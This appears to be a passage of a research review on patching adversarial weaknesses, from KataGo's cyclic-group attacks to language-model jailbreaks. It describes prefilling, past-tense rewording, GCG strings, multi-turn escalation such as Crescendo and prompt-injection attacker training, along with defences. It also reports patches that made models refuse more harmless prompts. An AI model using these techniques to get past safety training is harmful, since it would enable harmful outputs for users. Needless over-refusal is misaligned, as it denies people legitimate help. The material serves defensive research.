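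A tester could separate the two explanations without further training, because KataGo's networks and many of the games are public. The tester could run the May 2024 network, without search, on every position from the continuous attacker's wins against the December 2023 network. The patch covered the kind of ring in these games, so if the new network's estimates were right near the capture but wrong at earlier positions that were already lost, the errors would indicate an earlier-state gap. Running the same network on the big attacker's games, and comparing positions equally far from the capture, would show how much of the remaining error comes from the kind of ring.

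### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the problem unsolved, because the network can still misjudge a large enough ring with a rare combination of liberties and eyes.

Besides the repeated counting of liberties, Wu describes another shortcut that fails on rings. An eye is usually false, meaning the opponent can eventually destroy it, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. In a ring, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the whole group alive. A patch could correct the liberty count but leave this mistake, which is one way a variant gap could arise.

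Other researchers have tried changing the network instead of the training positions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues (2025) combined KataGo-style convolutional layers with transformer layers. They trained this mixed network and a purely convolutional one on a million human games, then tested both on 24 games by the original cyclic attacker. The mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%.

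The mixed network's average squared error in judging the rings also fell, from 2.58 to 1.07. If values run from −1 to 1, as they do in AlphaZero, a network that always output 0, for an even position, would have an error of 1. The mixed network was therefore much less confidently wrong, but on average no more accurate than a network that always output 0. The 24 games were a fixed set, so the result does not show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

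KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its developers released the first version that supports them on 29 July 2026 and added the first transformer networks to the main training run on 25 August. By mid-September they had reported that training was fast and healthy, but that the new networks were probably still weaker than they should be because of problems in training. The strongest network with a reliable rating on KataGo's website is now a transformer.

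Switching to transformers may help, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to the cyclic attack. It had far less training than KataGo's networks, and none of that training used seeded games. If KataGo's main run still includes seeds, its transformers have trained on cyclic positions in a way that Tseng's did not.

KataGo's ratings don't show how well its networks resist the cyclic attack. They come from about 2.1 million games in which the networks play one another, and a network can do very well in these while still losing to an attacker that plays badly everywhere except around the cycle. Tseng and colleagues also left out the larger convolutional networks that KataGo introduced in May 2024, because attacking them would have required extra software work. Nobody seems to have tested a newly trained attacker on those networks since, or on the transformers that followed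 them.

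## Retraining on whole games against the attacker

KataGo's seeded games begin after the ring has formed, so they leave out the moves that build it. Tseng and colleagues trained a defender over nine rounds on complete games against the attacker, from the empty board to the capture. The final defender still lost to new attackers, which suggests that the missing moves were not the whole problem. In one of the new attacks, the defender made its decisive mistake one move before the capture.

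### Nine rounds of defence and attack

The first round began with an unpatched KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, the researchers trained the defender against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, then froze the defender and trained the attacker further against it. Games against the attacker made up 18% of the defender's training games, compared with a few tenths of a percent for KataGo's seeded positions. The other 82% were ordinary self-play games, included to preserve general strength.

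The defender learned moves from both sides of a self-play game but only from its own side of a game against the attacker, so games against the attacker supplied about 10% of the data on moves. In trial runs, raising that share to 20% or more often made the defender much weaker at ordinary Go, and cutting it to 5% or less made it slower to learn to resist the attacker. The training data also kept the games from all earlier rounds, so the defender continued to train against old attacks.

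| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | The new attacker's ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | Surrounds a small living group and has an eye of its own |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | Surrounds a very large group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | Smaller, nearer the centre, less regular |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | Forms when KataGo enters the attacker's territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | Forms in the same way, but is larger |
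| 6 | 38 | 304 | Much like round 5 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | Surrounds a group with one to three kos |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | Surrounds a group with usually one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | Surrounds a small diamond of stones |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

The attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. Tseng and colleagues suspect they could have skipped about 420 GPU-days of round 4, when the attacker was training against a half-finished version of the defender.

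### The defenders beat every attacker except the next one

At 256 visits, each defender soon won over 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on, and it also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. It rarely reached 100%, although the attackers are poor players. In round 1, progress stopped after 14 of the 61 GPU-days, and the researchers used the rest trying to reach 100%, without success.

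With very little search, the defenders still lost often. During round 9, the defender's win rate at 300 visits stayed around 97% throughout, while its win rate at 8 visits rose from 49% to 74%. The network therefore kept improving long after the win rate with more search had levelled off. A developer who tracked only the 300-visit win rate would have missed both the remaining weakness and the improvement.

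The attacker from round 9 then won 59% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training took 26% as much compute as the defender's, counting the original attacker and all nine rounds. The last round, the only one in which it trained against this defender, took less than 4%.

That attacker had the advantage of following the defender through every round. An outsider would usually see only the finished program, so Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers against the final defender alone. At 512 visits, the *atari* attacker won 81% of games and the *stalling* attacker won 91%, but at 4,096 visits they won only about 4% and 5%. Retraining on whole games had made the defender harder for an outsider to beat when it searched deeply.

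It is uncertain how much harder, because an attacker's progress is difficult to predict. The original attacker improved little for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The round-9 attacker never trained against an opponent using more than 512 visits, yet its strategy works against one using 65,536.

The win rates that Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues measured against the seeded networks don't show whether training on whole games protected KataGo better than training on seeded positions, because the attackers differ too much. Testing each attacker against the other program gives a better comparison. The round-9 attacker won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the seeded network from December 2023, which it had never played before. The continuous attacker, trained against that seeded network, won only 5% against the final whole-game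 defender.

This favours whole games, although the round-9 attacker had also received more training than the continuous one. But at four visits, where the result depends almost entirely on the network, the seeded network held up better than the whole-game defenders. The seeded network had a newer design and a year of seeded training, so this doesn't prove that seeding works better. Still, the results show no sign that including the early moves repaired the network itself more completely.

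Retraining on whole games also made the network somewhat weaker at ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final defender lost 66% of its games to the network it had started from, though it was still far stronger than any human.

### Whole games need not correct the early moves

These results show that retraining can fail even when the training games include every step leading to the failure. The defender's early play may not have improved, because training on whole games rewards changes to early moves only if those moves affect the result.

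Suppose the defender first learns to save the ring at the last moment and wins 97% of its games against the frozen attacker. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the average outcome target for the early positions in those games is 0.97. This is the correct value against that attacker, whether or not building the ring was wise. The defender can therefore keep building rings and lose very few games to that attacker.

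The early moves may still matter, because the next attacker can exploit the same habit by making a ring that the defender does not know how to save. To change those moves, a developer would need an attacker that often wins once the ring exists, or a separate penalty for building rings. In Go such a penalty would often be wrong, because many rings are safe.

### How late the mistakes came

The atari attack gives the clearest evidence about timing. A group is "in atari" when it has one liberty left, so the opponent can capture it on the next move. This attacker leaves many of its own stones in atari and leads KataGo to build a ring that includes several *bamboo joints*. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a gap of two empty points. If the opponent plays on one point, the owner plays on the other, so the pairs normally can't be separated.

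After surrounding the ring, the attacker threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo makes the usual reply and connects. But the connecting stone fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the attacker captures the entire ring on its next move. KataGo could have escaped by capturing one of the many stones in atari instead.

In one game the ring had formed by move 102, and the attacker spent over 100 moves surrounding it. At move 217 the attacker threatened a joint. KataGo connected at moves 218 and 220, each time reducing the ring's liberties, and made the fatal mistake at move 222. The attacker captured the ring at move 223.

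The last avoidable state here is the position immediately before KataGo's fatal move. The defender had trained on nine rounds of complete games, but it still misplayed this position because the ring was of an unfamiliar kind. Neither a gap in training on earlier states nor the distance to the capture, which is a single move, can explain that. As in the original attack, the network probably steers the search away from the right moves, though 4,096 visits are usually enough to find them.

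The attack that still works against deep search has a longer delay between KataGo's mistake and the capture. In a game between the round-9 attacker and the final defender at 65,536 visits, the attacker finished its diamond at move 39, and KataGo closed a ring around it by move 80. The ring was already lost when the attacker finished encircling it at move 193, but the attacker didn't capture it until move 231. KataGo's decisive mistake therefore came at least 38 moves before the capture. As with the earlier cyclic attacks, a long delay seems to make a mistake harder to correct by search.

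The stalling attack complicates this pattern. In one game, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came at move 232, but the attacker did not capture it until move 341. Yet this attack also fails at 4,096 visits. The attacker may simply have waited, since it had no need to capture a ring that couldn't escape. For search, the number of moves a forced capture would take matters more than how long the attacker delayed, and the game record doesn't show that number.

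The stalling attacker, named for passing on its first few turns, also builds long groups near the edge of the board. But its rings occupy similar places to those in the original attack, and the group inside the ring looks much the same. The final defender had trained against the original attack in round 1 and kept those games in its data. At 512 visits, it still lost 91% of games to the stalling attacker, which formed a similar ring from a different opening.

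The different opening may have changed the rest of the board so much that KataGo failed to recognize a familiar ring. The long edge groups may also have drawn its play away from the ring by leaving many small but worthwhile moves elsewhere. In either case, KataGo's decisive mistake came late in the game, although the attack had changed early on.

The attackers in rounds 4 to 6 also changed an early step in the chain. Most cyclic attackers build the inside group first and let KataGo surround it. These attackers instead claimed some territory, with the stones that would become the inside group at its edge. KataGo then entered the territory, cut that group off and formed a ring around it.

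Perhaps the first three rounds had made KataGo more reluctant to surround a group in the usual way, so the attacker needed another route. That would be evidence that whole-game training had changed KataGo's early moves. But KataGo surrounded the diamond in the usual way in round 9, so any reluctance did not last. The attacker could also have found the new route by chance, since an attacker tends to refine the first strategy that works. The attackers in rounds 5 and 6 were weak once the defender had at least 16 visits, so this early change did not lead to an especially effective attack.

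### Can a developer collect enough attacks?

The results fit Wu's view that rings come in too many kinds for KataGo to learn from the few it meets. Besides differing in size, eyes and inside groups, rings may have solid or loose connections. A ring's liberties may depend on a ko or on preparatory moves by the attacker, and it may even contain a second ring. Ordinary races between large groups vary just as much, and professionals still find many of them difficult after a lifetime of study.

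Wu lists about ten such features. If each had only two values and every combination could occur, there would be about a thousand kinds of ring, and nine rounds of training would cover very few of them.

The defenders learned something more general than the particular rings in their data. Each successive defender through round 4 was better at resisting the continuous attacker, which none of them had played against, but the improvement stopped after that. People generalize far more easily, and the differences between the nine rounds hardly matter to someone who understands one cyclic attack.

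Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. On average, a round took 31 GPU-days for defence and 568 for attack. At that rate, a thousand attacks would take about 568,000 GPU-days, nearly 14 times the compute behind KataGo's May 2024 network. The plan becomes practical only if attacks take much less compute or training against each one helps the defender resist many others.

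Tseng and colleagues propose latent adversarial training as a way to generate attacks with less computation. It disturbs the network's internal signals directly instead of searching for moves that would disturb them. They also suggest training methods that maintain many different strategies, and defences that keep updating while an attacker is still learning.

### Retraining simulated humanoids

The same pattern had appeared in a very different setting. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned two-player games by self-play. In one game, *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The attacker played the blocker and won 86% of episodes. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The runner won 99% of the time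 when it couldn't see the attacker's position, so the sight of the attacker was causing the falls.

They then retrained the runner on complete episodes against this attacker, and the attacker's win rate dropped to around 10%. New attackers trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had. Like the first attacker, the new ones lay on the ground, but they also physically tripped the runner.

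The new attackers could beat the original runner too, so the weakness to tripping was there before the patch. The round-9 attacker in Go likewise beat every earlier defender. In both cases, the patch fixed the weakness the first attacker used but left another that already existed. Gleave and colleagues saw some progress, because the new attackers had to physically interfere with the runner instead of just confusing it.

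The experiment also shows why Tseng and colleagues kept so much self-play in their mixture. A runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play a normal opponent. One trained against both did better, but the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. The loss was smaller in the quantum error-correction experiment, where *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* reports that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary data from about 96% to 94.5%.

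### Training against many opponents at once

Gleave and colleagues suggested training against a growing population of attackers instead of one. Czempin and Gleave tested a simple version in two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). The opponents differed only in their random starting weights. The defender and each opponent trained for 25 million steps. A new attacker then trained against the frozen defender for up to 50 million steps.

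In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by tagging each other with a beam. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating a program trained by ordinary self-play. Training the program against a population of 80 opponents almost doubled the training an attacker needed, but used about 80 times as much compute. Attackers that kept training eventually beat these programs too, on average.

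The attackers' results against self-play programs, by contrast, got worse after about 20 million steps. Czempin and Gleave suspect that unstable attacker training caused this, rather than a strength of self-play. The decline still means that the population's advantage depends on when the comparison stops.

In Simple Push, an aggressor has to work out which of two landmarks its opponent is heading for. Training against two opponents made the aggressor much more robust, and training against up to 16 brought no clear further benefit. An attacker had to train at least as long as its victim to gain an advantage, and even with twice as much training the advantage was small.

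Czempin and Gleave explain the difference by the number of high-level strategies each game allows. Simple Push allows only a handful. Their explanation fits Wu's account of KataGo. If the number of opponents a defence must train against grows with the number of distinct strategies, Go is a hard case because it has many kinds of ring, even though they all belong to one recognisable attack.

Cooperative games pose another problem, because an attacker can ruin the shared score by refusing to play, without exposing any weakness in its partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a way to train attackers that avoid such sabotage. In a simulated kitchen, one attacker's partner relied on the two moving around each other clockwise, and the attacker learned to block all progress by not doing so. In a coin-collecting game, programs trained with this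 method scored well against two kinds of newly trained attacker, which is a better result than in KataGo, though in a much simpler game.

### Language models trained against a learning attacker

Recent work on language models has replaced the frozen attacker with one that learns alongside the defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a model in this way to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make it answer harmful requests. The researchers then tested it with three established attack methods that adapt their prompts to the model, and with the attacker from training:

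| Attack | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% |
| Attacker from training | 55.6% | 11.3% |

This defence mainly aimed to stop readable prompts like those PAIR and TAP write, and the success of both attacks fell by about 80% or more. The success of GCG, which searches for effective strings of characters that often look like nonsense, fell by only about 60%. The protection carried over to attacks outside the training, but less well to GCG, which differed most from the attacks used in training.

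In a much larger experiment at OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained an attacker to find *prompt injections*, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. The training used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as KataGo's attackers settled on one kind of ring. With many defenders, it had to find each one's weakness. Attacks found against one of nine defenders often failed when the researchers replayed them on the other eight. In smaller controlled runs, defenders trained against an attacker that kept learning were also more robust on unfamiliar tests than those trained against a frozen one.

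OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 and checked directly for something like a variant gap. It trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out whole datasets and every task in which the model worked as a coding agent. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could repeatedly try and refine attacks on the model, and it succeeded in under 4% of attempts.

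These results suggest that training on a large and varied set of attacks can protect a system against attacks well beyond those it trained on, as Tseng and colleagues had hoped for Go. But GPT-Red had learned by attacking models up to GPT-5.5 and did not train further against GPT-5.6. In Go, attackers repeatedly defeated the patched program after training further against it. Wallace and colleagues describe robustness as "far from solved".

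Their method also resembles KataGo's seeded games more than training on whole games. In the prompt-injection tasks, the defender resumes from the point where the attack appears, so the training covers what it does after reading the planted instructions but not the choices that led it to read them.

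## Where refusal training takes hold in an answer and a conversation

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and jailbreaks are prompts that get round this training. Refusal training mostly changes how an answer begins, and a model that has begun a harmful answer often continues it. If safety training corrected only the states closest to the visible failure, models would instead tend to begin harmful answers and then stop.

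In a conversation, however, the openly harmful request often comes last, after several harmless-looking ones. Training on that request could leave the earlier turns uncorrected, as the hypothesis predicts.

### The first few words of an answer

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the request plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token.

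Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured how much safety training had changed two models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, at each position in an answer. They took 330 harmful instructions and generated a harmful answer to each. At position k in an answer, they calculated

D(k) = Σ P(v) × log [P(v) / B(v)]

where the sum covers every possible next token v. P(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives v after the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and B(v) is the probability from the model before safety training. This quantity, the *KL divergence*, is 0 where training has changed nothing. In both models it was far higher over the first few tokens than later on.

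In the extreme case, training could reduce the probability of the first harmful token to 0 but leave the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The whole answer would then have probability 0 × 1 = 0, and the model would look safe. But some interfaces let users write the beginning of the model's answer, which is called *prefilling*. When five tokens of a harmful answer were prefilled, the safety-trained Llama-2 produced a harmful continuation 42% of the time.

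A few opening words can also prevent harmful answers. Without safety training, Llama-2 answered 68.6% of the harmful instructions and Gemma 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues began the answers with a short apology and refusal, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%.

In ordinary use, refusing at the first token is enough, just as saving a ring of stones at the last moment is enough in Go. The model almost never gets partway into a harmful answer, so its behaviour there doesn't matter. Prefilling defeats this fix by writing the start of the answer for the model, which puts it past the point that training protected. Unlike a Go player whose ring can no longer be saved, the model can still avoid the failure, because it can stop at any token before it has written something seriously harmful.

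Qi and colleagues trace the weakness to the states that appear in training. People who write example answers don't normally start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers. Once these reliably begin with a refusal, the model almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer and receives no correction there. As with the seeded games in Go, training fails to correct the states it leaves out, but here those states come late in the chain.

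The training signal may also contribute to weak alignment at later positions in an answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once a refusal has begun, the original model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens change the weights only slightly. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the weakness to a training signal concentrated on the early tokens.

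Further experiments by Qi and colleagues suggest that these models' safety depends on the first few tokens of their answers. Training the safe Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates, and its predictions changed most at the first tokens. After the full training, the rate was 88.9% with ordinary training but 4.6% with a modified training rule that strongly resisted changes to the first five tokens and only weakly resisted changes to later ones.

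### Learning to recover from a bad start

To correct the later states, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on answers to 256 harmful requests. Half the time the answer was a refusal from the start, and otherwise it switched abruptly to a refusal after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. The method resembles KataGo's seeded games.

| Harmful tokens already in the answer | Harmful continuations before recovery training | After |
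|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

This is one of the few experiments to measure a patch's effect at different points in the failure chain. But all four depths fall within the range the new training covered, so the table doesn't show whether the correction would extend beyond that range.

The training also helped against attacks that do not prefill the answer. The success rate of GCG's character-string attacks fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another. Many such attacks work by making the model more likely to begin by agreeing, so a model that can recover from that opening should resist them better.

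*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar deepening from a staged training schedule. Across three models, average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with standard preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and 9.0 with the staged schedule. The test answers came from the same distribution as the training data, so these figures measure depth, not resistance to unfamiliar attacks. However, the staged models also resisted prefilling better.

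A language model may already contain much of the information it needs to stop a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the model's turn partway through its answers. The network's internal signals at this marker clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the answers got longer. The signals at ordinary tokens were much less informative. A patch may therefore only need to connect the network's existing judgement to its choice of the next word. KataGo's failure is harder to patch this way, because its network rates many doomed rings as safe.

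Recovery is harder to train in models that reason at length before they answer, since their reasoning can go wrong in many ways. *Self-ReSET* (2026) criticises earlier work for neglecting which unsafe states a model should learn to recover from. Recoveries that an expert writes in advance may start from mistakes the model would never make. Salimans and Chen's Atari agent had a similar problem when small disturbances took it off its recorded route.

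Another approach moves the decision ahead of the reply instead of spreading it out. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment of the conversation, commits to a decision and then replies. The changes from training are spread over the assessment, peak near the decision and fade after it. Overwriting the decision changed the safety of the reply in both directions, so the reply still depends heavily on an early choice, though training also made the reply itself somewhat safer.

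### One request or many turns

In the simple chain from the opening section, the system fails only if it misses every way out. In a conversation, an attacker needs only one harmful reply. If each turn has an independent probability p of producing one, the probability over T turns is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

If each turn independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success over five turns is 41%. A conversation can therefore be a better attack than a single request simply because it offers more attempts.

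The same arithmetic weakens safety guarantees. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a guaranteed probability of safety at each turn. A guarantee of 0.9 per turn becomes 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, over ten turns. The paper shows that the bound improves to βᵏ over k turns if safety carries over reliably from one turn to the next, where β measures the reliability of that carryover. With β = 0.99, the guarantee over ten turns is 0.90. But gradual attacks are designed to weaken this persistence.

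In the best-known comparison of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), human testers using multiple turns succeeded more often than automated single-turn attacks. The paper tested four defences built on Llama-3-8B. Up to three experienced testers tried each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes per attempt. Against the three defences with public weights, their success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, they succeeded on 70.4% of requests, although its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks in a different test setup.

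More than 91% of the testers' successes took more than one turn. But the testers could also disguise and reword requests, and the experiment had no condition that limited them to a single turn. Their advantage over the automated attacks could have come from extra turns, more inventive wording or more attempts. Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing the human and automated results.

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) reports a similar weakness with an automated attacker. The circuit breakers defence alters internal signals associated with harmful answers and was among the strongest against single-turn attacks. Crescendo, an attack that moves gradually from harmless questions towards a harmful one, still obtained answers that the defence would normally block. Exploiting the multi-turn weakness therefore doesn't require human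 skill, but Crescendo's wording also differs from that of the single-turn attacks.

### Does training on the harmful request fix the conversation?

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five models on 400 single-turn harmful requests, each paired with a safe answer and a rejected one. They then tested the models with seven multi-turn attacks, five of which adapted to the model's replies.

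Standard training on the single requests generalized poorly to the seven attacks. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks succeeded on average 59.9% of the time before training, 60.3% after ordinary training on the safe answers and 58.9% after standard preference training. On Qwen-3.6-27B, all seven comparison methods made the model more vulnerable, raising the average success rate from 47.1% to between 54.7% and 59.4%.

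TRACE instead gives the early tokens of a refusal credit for what comes later. It compares the original model with a copy from which researchers have removed the internal direction that produces refusals. For the token at position j in the safe answer, let rⱼ be the log-probability under the original model minus the log-probability under the copy. The credit is

Gⱼ = rⱼ + λ × Gⱼ₊₁

where λ controls how much credit moves back from later tokens. Suppose a refusal has only two tokens, with r = 1 for the first and r = 1.5 for the second. With λ = 0, the second token gets more credit. With λ = 0.5, the first gets 1 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 and moves ahead. Tokens with more credit generally receive more weight in training.

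On Llama-3.1-8B, the attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time when no credit was passed back (λ = 0), 27.1% with λ = 0.5 and 40.3% with λ = 0.9, so passing back too much credit lost most of the benefit. Across all five models, TRACE reduced the average success rate to 29.0%, compared with 51.9% for the best alternative on each model.

Some of the comparison figures look unreliable. The untrained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-27B have identical results on all seven attacks, to two decimal places, which is probably a copying error. The tests of λ don't depend on those figures. TRACE also made Llama refuse 17.2% of harmless test prompts, up from 5.5%, and a model that refuses more of everything will be harder to attack. A milder setting reduced the refusal rate to 12.2%, close to the 11.8% for the rival method W-DOOR. At these rates, attacks succeeded 31.3% of the time against TRACE and 59.3% against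 W-DOOR, so excessive refusal does not explain most of the improvement.

The TRACE paper also derives a bound on how far training on single requests can protect a conversation:

R ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

R is the expected number of unsafe replies, and B measures the original model's risk in the same conversations. ρ is the share of this risk in states that have a counterpart in the training data. Training reduces the probability of unsafe tokens in those counterparts by a factor of at least e^Δ. ε is the mismatch between the trained states and the real ones, and L is any new risk in the states that training did not cover.

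If ρ = 0.8, Δ = 3, ε = 0.5 and L = 0, the bound is about 31% of B. If the mismatch ε rises to 1.5, the bound is no better than B, even though training worked just as well on its own examples. Because the wording of a request and its place in a conversation can both add to ε, the bound cannot distinguish variant gaps from earlier-state gaps.

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether training on earlier turns helps. They collected successful attack conversations and trained Qwen2.5-7B on safer replies to 4,777 turns where the model had given harmful answers. They trained another version on these turns plus 2,248 earlier ones that looked harmless but had helped the attack. They identified the earlier turns by removing turns one at a time and checking whether the final answer became safe. For these earlier turns, the training favoured helpful replies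 with tighter limits instead of refusals.

The table shows the success rates of three attacks, including the one that supplied the training conversations for the last two rows. SafeMT, from the developers of ActorAttack, and MUSE-D, from the developers of MUSE-A, are earlier multi-turn defences.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | ActorAttack | MUSE-A | He and colleagues' attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.2% | 51.6% | 87.8% |
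| SafeMT | 3.1% | 9.4% | 28.3% |
| MUSE-D | 30.8% | 6.3% | 50.9% |
| Harmful turns only | 17.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% |
| Harmful and earlier turns | 15.7% | 1.9% | 9.4% |

Adding the earlier turns reduced the average success rate from 9.64% to 9.01%. The percentages match a test set of 159 requests, which would make the difference three fewer successes for ActorAttack, one more for MUSE-A and one fewer for the third attack. Nearly all the protection came from the harmful turns. This is expected if a late fix is enough, since the attack fails when the model refuses the final request, however it answered the earlier ones.

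The SafeMT and MUSE-D rows look more like variant gaps. Each defence did best against the attack from its own developers and much worse against the strongest attacker. MUSE-D's training data already included risky intermediate turns, so a lack of earlier turns cannot easily explain its failures.

Training on conversations can also help against attacks made in a single request. *MUSE* (2025), which introduced MUSE-D, reports that the success rate of a single-turn attack using several languages fell from 80.0% to 42.5% on Llama-3-8B, although the training used no single-turn attacks.

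He et al. and the TRACE researchers report whether attacks on their defences succeeded anywhere in the conversation, not how often the model failed at each turn. A tester could cut the same conversations off after each turn and compare the model's next reply before and after training. Doing this for both familiar and unfamiliar attacks would distinguish an earlier-state gap from a variant gap.

### The same request in different words

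A failure caused only by rewording a single request is a clear variant gap, because there are no earlier turns that could have contributed. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) changed only the tense of 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests. When they were put in the past tense, it complied with 57% on a single attempt and 88% within 20 attempts. In the future tense, it complied with 61% within 20 attempts. The large jump on the first attempt means that extra tries were not the main cause.

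The same experiment included R2D2, a model trained against GCG attacks, which use computer-generated strings of characters. This training did not protect it against requests reworded in the past tense, which raised its failure rate from 23% to 98%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then patched GPT-3.5 Turbo with refusals to 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, and tested it on 50 other requests. The share of these refusals in the training data made a large difference:

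| Share of past-tense refusals in training | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |

The patch therefore carried over to new requests in the trained tense. The model also refused more borderline harmless questions on the same topics, so it may have learned a rule that was too broad. The test after the patch covered the present and past tenses, so it doesn't show whether the future-tense attack still worked.

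A patch built from more varied attacks can protect against variants it did not include. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained a separate classifier to block jailbreaks before they reached the model. They started with one successful example of each of six attack strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy, aimed at different harmful requests. Averaged over three protected models, the classifier reduced attack success by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on variants not included in the patch.

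Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. The average success rate across both kinds of test was about 12% without them and about 1.3% with them. If a model can generate enough useful variants from one example, developers may not need to discover each variant separately, which KataGo's developers largely have to do.

However, Peng and colleagues wrote the variants in advance and did not train an attacker against the patched classifier. They acknowledge that attackers who knew the method might design attacks around it. One of the six strategies was Crescendo, but its test variants changed how the messages were encoded, not when the conversation became harmful. The experiment therefore measures a variant gap and provides little evidence about earlier turns.

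### Training against disturbances inside the network

Developers can also do adversarial training without collecting written attacks. Latent adversarial training, which Tseng and colleagues suggested for Go, teaches the model to behave safely despite disturbances to its internal signals. This training acts earlier in the network's computation rather than earlier in the conversation.

*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed using latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal signals, against failures that developers can't anticipate. The idea is that these signals represent concepts at a higher level than the words do, so one disturbance might stand in for many different inputs. Ordinary adversarial training can be too narrow to protect against unanticipated failures. In the paper's tests on image classifiers, it tended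 to make the network less robust to kinds of attack that were not used in training.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a version aimed at specific harmful behaviour. Let f(x) be the internal signals that a request x produces, and let g turn those signals into an answer. An attacker chooses a disturbance δ, up to a fixed size, to minimise

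Loss(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer)

The model then changes its weights to minimise

Loss(g(f(x) + δ), refusal)

The loss is low when the model gives the stated answer a high probability. The attacker therefore looks for a disturbance that would produce the harmful answer, and the model learns to refuse despite it. Sheshadri and colleagues applied the disturbances at four layers of the network, and only at the token positions of the request.

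They combined the method with refusal training and a related technique that disturbs the numerical representation of the input words. On Llama-3-8B, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | All three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

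Prefilling was only half as effective as it was against refusal training alone, even though the disturbances were never applied to the answer itself. Correcting how the network represents the request can evidently affect states later in the answer, because the model keeps using that representation as it writes. The table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the latent training rather than the input-level technique.

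The combined method also used far less compute than the training used for R2D2, which has to search for actual adversarial text. On Llama-2-7B, the combined method matched or beat that training on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network.

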